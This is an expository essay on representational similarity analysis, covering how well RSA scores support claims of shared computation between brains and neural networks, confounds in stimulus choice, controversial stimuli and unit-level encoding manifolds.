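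If the noise is Gaussian, equal in all directions and the same for every stimulus, the distance between two patterns determines how well a decoder can tell the stimuli apart. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain that the decoder should then read responses along the line through the two average responses, because directions at right angles to it hold no information about which stimulus appeared. If the noise differs between directions, the Mahalanobis distance *d* determines this instead. For two equally likely stimuli, the best decoder is right with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

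With System X's earlier noise variances of 4 and 1, *d* is 0.5 for dog and cat, 2 for dog and car, and about 2.8 for dog and truck. The best possible accuracies are 60%, 84% and 92%. Two systems with the same Mahalanobis distances make every pair of stimuli equally easy to tell apart. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show that, under these assumptions, the distances also determine how well nonlinear decoders perform, if the decoders have access to the whole population. This can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if two stimuli evoke the same average response but one evokes more variable responses, their distance is zero, yet a nonlinear decoder could partly distinguish them.

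### Similar is weaker than identical

No brain and model have identical RDMs, so we need to know what a high but imperfect score implies. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) answer this for several measures in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start with a target value for each stimulus, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. For each system, they find the linear readout that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights, and calculate how well the two readouts' outputs agree. They then average this agreement over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across stimuli. Scaled to a maximum of 1, this average is exactly linear CKA. Penalizing the readout's activity instead of its weights gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another common measure.

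This interpretation also applies to the whitened cosine when it coincides with linear CKA. Harvey and colleagues do not extend the result to Pearson or rank correlations between RDMs.

Similarity scores average over all the differences between stimuli, so a large difference that two systems share can hide a smaller one that they don't. Imagine two systems shown photos of a dog and a car taken from the front, and of a cat and a truck taken from the side. The dog and truck were photographed by day, and the cat and car at night. In both systems, the first unit responds with 3 to animals and −3 to vehicles. The second unit encodes the view in System V (1 for front, −1 for side) and the lighting in System L (1 for day, −1 for night). Linear CKA between the systems is 0.99, and their squared-distance RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.98. Yet a linear readout recovers the view perfectly from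 V and not at all from L. The large animal–vehicle difference dominates both scores, so they don't show whether the systems share information about the view.

Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the distance between two systems is small after suitable normalisation, their best readouts must give similar outputs on average. Similar average outputs imply a small distance only when the difference between the systems is concentrated in a few dimensions.

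More recent work asks what a particular kind of reader could extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build on a quantity called usable information. For a representation *Z*, a property *Y* and a family of readers 𝒱, such as all linear ones, it is

*I*(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the lowest average prediction error that any reader in 𝒱 can reach without seeing *Z*, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the lowest it can reach with *Z*. Two representations that look different to a linear reader may be equivalent to a more powerful one, so similarity is always relative to the reader.

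Almudévar and Ortega connect this to model stitching, in which researchers attach the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connector. Good performance in one direction does not show that two representations contain the same information. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the connector, but the output may not be able to replace the input, because the layer may have discarded information that can't be recovered. They also prove that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they support every task computed from that input equally well. Equal performance on one task does not imply the same information, since two networks can both tell cats from dogs while only one keeps a record of the background. The theorem applies only when the information is identical, so an RSA score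 of 0.7 does not provide a partial guarantee.

### The results that made the inference attractive

A comparison between species did much more than mathematics alone to persuade neuroscientists. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed two monkeys and four people 92 colour photographs of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, fruit and tools. They measured responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing on the underside of the brain. In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 IT neurons one at a time, and each neuron's response was its average firing rate in a 140-millisecond window. In the people, fMRI measured 316 IT voxels while the participants attended to colour changes in a small cross at the centre of the screen.

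The human and monkey RDMs, both built from correlation distances, had a Pearson correlation of 0.49. A correlation that high almost never appeared in 10,000 random relabellings of the pictures. Both RDMs separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces from bodies among the animate ones.

A shared division into a few categories can produce a fairly high correlation by itself, as it did for Systems X and Y, so the correlations within categories are more informative. They were 0.51 among animate objects, 0.20 among inanimate ones and 0.66 among images of humans. There was no match among the 12 human faces (−0.05), perhaps because each species represents its own members' faces in a special way, or because 12 pictures are too few. Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded that primate IT may use a common code. They also ran the pictures through several simple models, based on colour, outline or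 the response properties of early visual areas, and none produced the category clusters.

In the same study, the RDM of human IT correlated at 0.38 with that of human early visual cortex, which handles features such as edges and shows almost no category structure. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that similarity in shape carries over from one region to the other. Comparing this correlation with the 0.49 between species is not quite fair. Both human RDMs came from the same people and scans, so shared noise may have raised their correlation, while the switch from electrodes to fMRI probably lowered the one between species. Still, the result shows that a substantial correlation can arise between regions with different functions.

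The paper ended with an invitation to test more models on the same pictures. In 2014 Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reported results for 37 models. The best match to IT was a deep convolutional network, a type of network used to process images, which had learned to label objects from over a million photographs. Models that had learned without labels largely failed to reproduce the category clusters, and models that were better at categorising tended to match IT more closely. Even the best network did not fully match IT until the researchers reweighted its features and added some that separated animate objects from inanimate ones and faces from everything else. The results made it appealing to think that a network that learns to recognise objects arrives at the same solution as the brain.

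In 2021, Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks of quite different designs matched human IT about equally well, so a good match no longer distinguished one design from another. The link between performance and brain match has also weakened. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) fits a linear classifier to each system's responses and correlates the classifiers' outputs image by image. On this measure, networks that scored higher on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test, aligned less well with recordings from monkeys. The result held under several changes to the analysis, such as keeping 10 or 50 components of the activity instead of 25. Because the measure is not RSA, this does not overturn the 2014 scores, but better recognition can no longer count as a sign of a more brain-like representation.

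### Do AI models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim about AI models in general, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They proposed that this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's theory that worldly things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

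*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the ideal representation, larger models should match brain recordings better, and so should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

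The main challenge comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), which found that some of the apparent convergence arises because similarity scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to learning. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the larger pair has many more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to estimate the scores that chance would produce, then corrected for them.

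After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for CKA and Procrustes distance, which take all the distances into account. It remained for measures that compare only each item's nearest neighbours in the two networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that larger models are increasingly alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. RSA with Euclidean distances compares how far apart items are.

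Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend, so the overall geometries might still be converging. They agree that overlap between neighbours is weak evidence for the full claim, because two networks can have overlapping neighbours and still differ in many other ways.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made language models less alike, which is harder to fit into the Platonic picture. It compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose parameters were random. One plausible explanation is that an untrained network mostly passes on the similarities already present in its input, so any two such networks share them. Whatever the reason, two models can have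 a CKA above 0.8 without having learned the same thing.

### The argument and its hidden premise

Written out in full, the inference from a high score to shared computation looks like this:

1. The RDMs of the two systems agree closely over the tested stimuli.
2. They would agree about as closely over other stimuli relevant to the task.
3. Systems whose RDMs agree this closely make nearly the same properties available to a linear readout.
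4. Both systems use those properties to perform the task.
5. Systems that compute differently would rarely have RDMs that agree this closely.

Therefore, the two systems probably compute in the same way.

An RSA score directly measures only agreement over the tested stimuli. Resampling the stimuli gives some idea of how far that agreement extends to similar ones, and the theorems about decoding support the inference that similar properties are available in both systems, at least on average. Whether the systems use those properties is a separate question, as the ripe apple example showed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen accept the point, and say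 that researchers can test for use by altering the activity and studying the effect on behaviour.

The last premise seldom appears in print, yet most of the argument's force comes from it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. The odds that two systems share a computation, after a match, are

odds before the match × P(match | same computation) / P(match | different computation)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that systems with the same computation match 90% of the time and systems with different computations match 60% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of a shared computation from 50% to only 60%. Even if systems with the same computation always matched, the probability would rise only to 62.5%. But if systems with different computations instead matched just 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18 and the probability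 95%. A high score is therefore evidence of a shared computation only to the extent that systems with different computations are unlikely to get one.

Repeating the comparison does not necessarily strengthen the evidence. Ten independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds of shared computation by about 58. But if all ten comparisons use the same pictures and the first match was an accident, whatever caused it will probably cause the others too.

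Nobody has measured the 60% or the 5% for brains, but the evidence so far suggests that the figure is not small for loose criteria. Early visual cortex and IT match to a fair degree, and untrained language models match each other better than trained ones do. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a related problem for regression, where one network's activity can predict another's well even though the two compute different functions. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace some false matches to stimuli in which different properties vary together. If convergence is real, it is a reason to expect brains and capable models to share a solution, but it also means that almost any capable model would match, so a match would be little evidence for the particular model being tested.

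The best way to answer this objection is to use a harder test. Few systems that compute differently should reach a narrow noise ceiling on varied stimuli, match within categories as well as between them, and outscore every serious rival. The human–monkey match is stronger evidence than a correlation of 0.49 would be on its own, because it also held within categories, which is one part of such a test.

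### What philosophers make of the evidence

Some philosophers of science frame the dispute in terms of mechanisms: a model explains object recognition if its parts and activities correspond to those that produce the ability in the brain. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2021 that deep networks already meet this standard at a suitably abstract level. Cameron Buckner had proposed in 2018 that deep networks and visual cortex share one type of mechanism. None of them examined RSA closely, but Kieval did, and concluded that a match can reveal causal patterns common to both systems. Kieval also warns that uncritical choices about how to abstract from messy neural data can bias the conclusions.

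Bojana Grujičić rejected this use of RSA in 2024, partly because its conclusions can depend on the choice of distance measure. Correlation distance ignores the overall level of a region's activity, while Euclidean distance includes it, so they imply different assumptions about which feature of the activity carries the information. An fMRI study by Fernando Ramírez and colleagues shows that this choice can change a conclusion. They recorded responses to faces at five angles, from one profile to the other, in a region that responds strongly to faces. The data best fitted neurons that each respond most to a single view when the researchers used correlation distance, but fitted neurons that respond alike to mirror-image views equally well when they used Euclidean distance. Grujičić argues that researchers rarely ask which measure is relevant to recognising objects, and that until they do, RSA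 cannot show which mechanism a network and a brain have in common.

The decoding results show that Euclidean distance is the right choice for claims about what a linear readout can recover, or Mahalanobis distance where the noise is uneven. Matching correlation distances guarantee that a linear readout can recover the same information from both systems only for patterns whose average level and overall strength have been removed. The mathematics cannot show whether the neurons that receive a region's output use its overall level.

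Grujičić also objects that a network relying on texture and a brain relying on shape could arrange objects alike, just as the two people in the earlier example place dogs at the same positions on different axes. This could happen if things with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes. Kieval's inference from a common geometry to a common causal pattern would then fail. This is the stronger objection because no choice of distance measure removes it.

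Grujičić also denies that current networks show even how the brain might recognise objects, and contrasts them with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling's model is highly simplified, but it identifies one factor, people's wish not to be in a local minority, that is enough to produce segregation. A large trained network isolates no such factor. This standard is rather high, because a network that recognises objects does establish that certain ingredients are sufficient, even if nobody knows which of them matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry about the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that without an account of how a system uses its representations, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared grasp of reality.

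Grujičić also proposes a test of whether a distance measure is relevant. Researchers would measure how similar several networks' geometries are, then check whether the networks with the most similar geometries also make the most similar mistakes on unusual images, such as silhouettes and drawings. If two networks had nearly the same geometry but made different mistakes, the measure would be missing something that matters for recognition.

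## Choosing stimuli that can tell rival explanations apart

An RDM contains only the distances between the stimuli researchers chose to show. Two systems with matching RDMs arrange those stimuli similarly, but they may arrange other stimuli quite differently. The choice of stimuli therefore affects how often systems that compute differently will still match, and so how much evidence a match provides.

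### When two features have the same geometry

Suppose one system responds only to how round an object is, and another only to how glossy it is. On a scale from 0 to 10, six objects have these values:

| Object | Roundness | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 8 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 2 |
| Ball of wool | 9 | 1 |
| Porcelain dog | 2 | 9 |

If an experiment uses only the balloon, light bulb, dog and fox, the two systems' RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.92, because the round objects are also the glossy ones. Adding the ball of wool and the porcelain dog lowers the correlation to −0.19, although neither system has changed.

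Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this kind of overlap a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). An ordinary confound is a feature that happens to occur with a category, as when pictures of cows might have grass in the background. In a second-order confound, the distances between stimuli also match, so the closer two stimuli are in one feature, the closer they are in the other. Their example is surface reflectance and overall shape.

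Such confounds can have two effects. In the mimic effect, two systems that process their inputs in very different ways have similar geometries, as in the four-object experiment. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems rises or falls with the choice of stimuli, as it did when the wool and the porcelain were added.

The usual statistical safeguards don't detect this problem. Cross-validation corrects for noise in the recordings, but this problem comes from the choice of pictures. The bootstrap that van den Bosch and colleagues recommend doesn't help either, because if every round object in the experiment is glossy, every round object in every bootstrap sample will be glossy too.

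### Four studies of false matches

Dujmović and colleagues begin with two functions that they know exactly. Each takes points in a plane, whose axes stand for two made-up stimulus features, and assigns a similarity to every pair. The radial-basis kernel depends on the straight-line distance between two points **x** and **y**:

exp(−|**x** − **y**|² / 2*σ*²)

The constant *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The cosine kernel depends only on the angle between the points, seen from the origin:

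**x**·**y** / (|**x**| |**y**|)

In one dataset, 50 birds and 50 bicycles form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). In the other, 50 dogs and 50 aeroplanes form clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, so the radial-basis kernel separates the categories in each. The angle between the centres, measured from the origin, is 76 degrees for the birds and bicycles but zero for the dogs and aeroplanes. The table of similarities from the kernel therefore correlates strongly with the table based on angle in the first dataset and weakly in the second.

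The strong match is not very surprising, because almost any function that keeps two tight clusters apart will give high similarities within each cluster and low ones between them. Dujmović and colleagues also chose the functions and the data to demonstrate a false match, so the study shows only that one is possible.

Their second study uses VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then searched for ten positions in the image, one for each category, such that the distances between positions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories. They added a single pixel to every photograph at its category's position and trained another copy of VGG-16 on the altered photographs.

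The second network learned to classify by the pixel alone. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it, while the normal network was equally accurate either way. Yet on test images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the noise ceiling, about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. On images without the pixel, the score was low.

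Dujmović and colleagues tested further networks for which the distances between pixel positions were either unrelated to the category distances or ran opposite to them. These networks also classified perfectly by the pixel, but their RSA scores were much lower. The original pixel network might also have learned ordinary object features that only its final classification stage ignored, but shared object features would not explain why the pixel positions affected the scores so much.

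The design did favour a match in one respect. The researchers computed the scores from the five images in each category whose response patterns were most typical of it. This reduces the differences within categories and gives more weight to the differences between categories, which the differences in pixels resemble.

The third study replaces the normal network with recordings from IT in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The mark that indicated an image's category was now a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. The researchers placed the patches so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' IT recordings. They trained the patch networks from scratch so that the networks had no object features from earlier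 training.

These networks matched macaque IT about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs (no significant difference, *p* = 0.384). That comparison used averages for the eight categories, which left only 28 pairwise distances. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* repeats it for individual images, where the patch networks scored higher than those trained on ordinary photographs.

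However, the monkeys never saw the patches. The high scores came from comparing monkeys viewing the original images with networks viewing altered ones, whereas an ordinary RSA experiment would show both the same images. When the networks received the originals, the patch networks correctly scored low. The study still shows what could happen if a set of photographs contained a feature that a network used and a brain ignored, provided the distances between images on that feature followed the distances between the brain's responses to them.

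### Is the confound too artificial?

Dujmović and colleagues designed their fourth study to meet the reasonable objection that the second and third were contrived, since ordinary photographs don't contain pixels placed to fit a monkey's RDM. They took the 92 images from the earlier comparison of humans and monkeys and divided them into six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. This time they placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of the categories. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the image and those for humans and animals were near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

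They made five such arrangements and trained networks on 818 other images from the same categories. With the pixels present, these networks matched human IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did (*p* = 0.647). Networks trained on images whose pixels had random positions scored significantly lower.

This answers part of the objection. A confound only needs distances that follow the category hierarchy, so it does not have to be tuned to a particular brain. Many natural features probably meet this condition. A dog and a cat are likely to be more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship, so a system that used only one of these features could resemble a system that used another.

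But the researchers still inserted the confound, and the people in the scanner had again seen the original pictures. They did not identify a natural feature that explains a published match. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether confounds explain existing results. They also conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable, not just possible, which goes further than their evidence.

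The fourth study is perhaps stronger evidence against the test than against any particular model. A network that had learned to read six pixel positions did as well as one that had learned to recognise objects. On these 92 pictures, then, a model gains little in overall score by capturing anything beyond the categories. This result does not undermine the human–monkey match within categories, which reading those pixels could not easily produce.

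Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for a confound that no one had introduced deliberately. They used the same macaque recordings as the third study. Each image showed an object on a randomly chosen background, and some objects appeared in the same pose on several backgrounds. They fitted a regression to predict the monkeys' responses from a network's activity, then tested it on 168 pairs of images, giving the network either the image the monkey had seen or the same object on a different background. Changing the background cut the accuracy of the predictions by more than half for the four networks they tested.

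The scores therefore depended heavily on something other than the objects, even though Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, uses such predictions to measure object recognition. The result comes from regression, not RSA, and it doesn't show that networks and monkeys use different features. Neurons in IT may also respond to backgrounds. If they do, a network that predicts those responses has something in common with IT, but not necessarily the way it recognises objects.

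### The defenders' reply

The RSA studies are part of a wider dispute. In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that deep networks fail to explain most of what psychologists have found about human vision. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, including Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023) that networks are a language in which researchers can state many hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks does not refute the whole approach. For example, when researchers discovered that many networks rely too much on texture, others developed training methods that make networks rely more on larger-scale structure.

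They also reject the choice between large sets of natural images and controlled experiments, and want models to explain both kinds of data. Controlled experiments isolate one question but may miss what makes vision difficult in realistic conditions. Natural images cover those conditions, but because nobody selected them to decide between mechanisms, they may fail to do so. They also want studies to compare many models and report failures as well as successes.

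This is a good defence of building network models, but it does little to support the inference from a single high RSA score. The two sides agree on a good deal. In a shorter version of the RSA critique, presented at a workshop, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to manipulate images to remove the confounds. Dujmović and colleagues had also recommended wider sampling of stimuli, and they cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's 2021 finding that the match between networks and human visual cortex depends on the images tested.

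Another reply, following Churchland, is that the geometry itself is the representation, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the modulation effect still matters, because geometries that match on one set of stimuli may differ on another. Accepting the Churchland reply also means giving up what most vision scientists want to make, a claim about which features, such as shape or reflectance, the visual system uses to identify an object.

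### Stimuli that make models disagree

The defenders' most practical suggestion is to choose stimuli on which the models disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) introduced the idea for image recognition. A computer starts with random noise and gradually changes the image until two networks classify it differently. People then classify the image, and since they cannot agree with both networks, their answer counts against at least one.

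Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended this to the distances that RSA compares. They searched for stimuli that maximise

*U* = Σ *p*(*m*) *f*(*s*ₘ − *r*ₘ), summed over all models *m*

Here *p*(*m*) is the prior probability that model *m* is the best. *s*ₘ measures how well *m* predicts the distances in another copy of itself, trained from different starting weights, and *r*ₘ measures how well the best rival predicts the same distances. The second copy stands in for the brain or the person, so the formula measures how clearly the experiment would identify *m* if *m* were right.

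The function *f*(*x*) = −exp(−10*x*) makes the search focus on cases where the correct model scores below a rival. If the correct model scores 0.1 below its best rival, *f* is −2.72. If they tie, *f* is −1, and if the correct model scores 0.1 higher, *f* is −0.37. Moving the correct model from 0.1 behind to a tie therefore increases *f* by nearly three times as much as moving it from a tie to 0.1 ahead.

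Golan and colleagues tried this on faces, for which earlier studies had found several quite different models that predicted people's judgements almost perfectly. They compared six networks that shared the VGG-16 design but were trained on different tasks or images. One classified objects, two identified faces, and two learned to compress and reconstruct faces. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which is recovering the settings a computer-graphics face generator used to produce a picture.

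The researchers then made three sets of 144 synthetic faces and showed each set to 30 people, who arranged pairs of faces along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". One set was random, and another covered a wide range of distances in the generator's face space. No network was clearly best on either set. People agreed closely about the wide-ranging set, so its noise ceiling was high, but all six networks came near it. On the third set, which the researchers had optimised to make the networks' predictions differ, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgements significantly better than each of the other five. A second optimised set gave the same result.

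The wide-ranging set is a useful warning because an experiment using it would look good by the usual standards. Golan and colleagues point out that the inverse-rendering network had an advantage, since it was trained on images from the same generator that produced the test faces. They also advise using scores on such stimuli to rank models, not to measure how good a model is in absolute terms.

Optimised stimuli can distinguish only between the models being tested. If people judged faces by a feature that none of the six networks used, one of them would still match people's judgements best. The same problem remains unresolved in brain research. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that models that differ in many respects still score similarly when compared with brains, and asks whether current measures can distinguish more brain-like models from less brain-like ones.

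Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining RSA with methods such as CKA and regression. This can reveal that a result depends on one measure, but it can't reveal a confound in the pictures, since all the measures use the same ones. In *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, Ramirez (2026) objects more generally to counting agreement between methods as support. Similar RSA results can support incompatible conclusions about the neural code, depending on how the recordings were scaled and how noisy they were. Ramirez wants researchers to state how a proposed representation, the noise and the measuring process would together produce the data.

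### Similar words, different stages of reading

The choice of stimuli also matters when researchers use RSA to work out what a brain region does. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of the word DOUGH, which is spelled like TOUGH, sounds like SEW and is related in meaning to BREAD. If a region's response to DOUGH resembles its response to TOUGH, but not its responses to SEW or BREAD, the region presumably handles spelling.

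Chen, Martin and Fischer-Baum (2021), in *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes*, tested this logic on three toy models of reading. In a discrete model, each level of processing finishes before the next one begins. In a cascading model, a level passes on partial results while it is still working. In an interactive model, later levels also send activity back to earlier ones. At the time resolution of fMRI, similarity corresponded straightforwardly to level of processing only in the discrete model.

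For example, in a cascading system, reading DOUGH may partly activate TOUGH at the spelling level, which may then partly activate the pronunciation of TOUGH at the sound level. The two words would then look more similar at the sound level than their pronunciations are. With feedback, the influence can also run the other way, so that SEW, which rhymes with DOUGH, affects the spelling level. Because fMRI blurs together several seconds of activity, it cannot separate a level's first response from these later influences.

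Better-chosen words would help separate spelling from sound, but this problem would remain because the similarity at the "wrong" level is real. Chen and colleagues suggest using fully worked-out computational models to predict what RSA should find. Recordings with finer time resolution could also help, if the first response at each level comes early enough to stand out.

### A procedure for choosing stimuli

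It is safest to deal with second-order confounds before collecting any data. The researcher lists every feature that either system could plausibly be using, including dull ones such as colour, size and background. Earlier findings can suggest features to include. For example, many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, so a researcher testing whether a network and a brain share a representation of shape needs to list texture.

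The researcher then computes an RDM for each feature over the planned stimuli and correlates each pair of RDMs. Some features, such as average colour, come directly from the image, and others may need human ratings. The category labels should have an RDM too. Ten features give 45 correlations, but only those between features that offer rival explanations of the expected match matter. A correlation of 0.92, like the one between roundness and gloss in the first four objects, means the experiment can hardly distinguish the two features.

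There are two ways to break such a link. One is to hold a feature constant, for example by making every object equally glossy, so that gloss contributes nothing to the distances. The other is to cross the features by including round glossy, round matte, angular glossy and angular matte objects. Crossing makes the features independent, but their RDMs may still be correlated, so the RDMs are worth checking again. If the distance between two objects is 0 when they share a feature value and 1 when they differ, the correlation between the two RDMs is −0.5 with one object of each kind and −0.06 with five of each.

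Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Sometimes different participants can see different combinations. *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control* varies the stimulus locations between participants to separate the type of mental conflict in a task from the direction in which the stimuli lay. The analysis then compares response patterns between the 35 participants, but not within the same person.

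When researchers cannot cross the features, they can use statistics to remove some of the overlap. *Compositionality in the semantic network* uses partial correlations, which measure how well a model's RDM matches a brain region's after accounting for the RDMs of simpler baseline models. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) subtracts *α***K**⁰ from each network's similarity matrix **K**, where **K**⁰ contains the similarities already present in the input and *α* is chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. This assumes that the input's influence is linear and additive.

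Such corrections are sensitive to noise when two features' RDMs are highly correlated. Suppose a brain region's RDM correlates at 0.60 with the shape RDM and 0.55 with the texture RDM, and those two RDMs correlate at 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation is then 0.29 for shape and only 0.03 for texture, but if noise had swapped the 0.60 and the 0.55, the partial correlations would have been swapped too. Corrections also work only for features researchers have thought to measure, and Dujmović and colleagues doubt that any statistical method can fully remove unknown confounds from natural images.

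The last step is to repeat the comparison within categories. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* distinguishes graded similarity, in which items differ by varying degrees, from differences between categories. In the pixel studies, every image in a category had its pixel in the same place, so the pixel could not make one dog closer to a second dog than to a third. A confound of that kind therefore cannot explain why a network matches a brain on distances among dogs.

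The researcher should also recompute the feature correlations within each category, because shape and texture may be correlated among animals even if they are independent across the whole set. Each category needs its own noise ceiling and enough stimuli. For example, the 12 human faces in the human–monkey comparison gave only 66 distances.

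## When geometry and function come apart inside the network

Even with well-chosen stimuli, an RSA score can be misleading, because a network's geometry and its function are only loosely connected. Two networks can represent the stimuli with similar geometry while dividing the computation quite differently among their units. A network can compute two things equally well while its geometry reflects mostly one of them. Networks that compute exactly the same function can also have different RDMs. Most of the evidence comes from artificial networks, where researchers can control what a network learns and inspect every unit.

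### Comparing units instead of stimuli

RSA measures distances between stimuli, which are the rows of the table of recordings. An analyst can also measure distances between the units, the columns of the table, so that two units are close together if they respond similarly to the stimuli. Researchers call the resulting arrangement of units the encoding manifold.

When neurons are plotted by how they respond, the shape of the resulting cloud describes how the population divides up its work. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) gives two examples from mice. Neurons in the retina form clear clusters that correspond to known cell types. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, neurons don't form separate groups, and response patterns change smoothly across the cloud.

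Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed this organisation to see whether similarity scores would change too. They trained 40 small networks to classify handwritten digits, each starting from different random weights, and analysed a layer of 800 units. Twenty networks learned only to classify, while the other 20 were also trained with a clustering loss. Each unit has a preferred digit, the one it responds to most on average. The clustering loss is a penalty that is low when units with the same preferred digit respond alike and units with different preferred digits respond differently.

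Comparing two encoding manifolds brings back the correspondence problem, since nothing says which unit in one network goes with which unit in another. Bertram and colleagues therefore used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which searches for the best pairing:

GW² = min over *π* of Σ (*C*ᵢₖ − *C*′ⱼₗ)² *π*ᵢⱼ *π*ₖₗ

Here *C* contains the distances between units in one network and *C*′ those in the other. The weight *π*ᵢⱼ is the share of the total assigned to pairing unit *i* with unit *j*, and a unit may be split among several partners. The distance between the networks is small if some pairing makes the two sets of distances agree. Bertram and colleagues rescale it to a similarity, where 1 means the two clouds of units have the same shape and 0 means the match is no better than with a cloud collapsed to a single point.

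The table compares both kinds of network with the ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (*R*²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is significant. A clustered network is as similar to an ordinary one by RSA as two ordinary networks are to each other, although its units are organised very differently. But when Bertram and colleagues made the clustering penalty five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and the similarity of the encoding manifolds fell to 0.284.

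They also looked for differences in how the networks reach their answers. To estimate how much a unit contributes to the network's score for a digit, they multiplied its activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the score. In the ordinary networks, the contributions to a digit were spread about as widely as if 370 units had contributed equally, compared with about 315 in the clustered networks. The contributions to different digits also overlapped less in the clustered networks, with an average cosine of 0.41 instead of 0.46, so these networks relied somewhat more on separate groups of units for separate digits. These differences are highly significant but not large, since each digit still drew on hundreds of units.

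The evidence that the networks behave differently is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks classified 31.8% correctly and the clustered ones 28.2%, averaged over three levels of blur. The difference between these averages was significant, but the difference was not significant at any single level. The clustered networks were already slightly less accurate on sharp images (98.3% against 98.6%).

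### A few neurons can reproduce the score

Bertram and colleagues next tested what fraction of a population is needed for a high score. Using recordings of 1,139 neurons from mouse retina and 630 from V1, they compared subsets with the full population on eight measures, including DSA. When they picked the most informative neurons, about 5% of the population (fewer than 60 neurons in the retina and just over 30 in V1) was enough to bring the scores close to their maximum. For RSA and CKA, even neurons picked at random did nearly as well.

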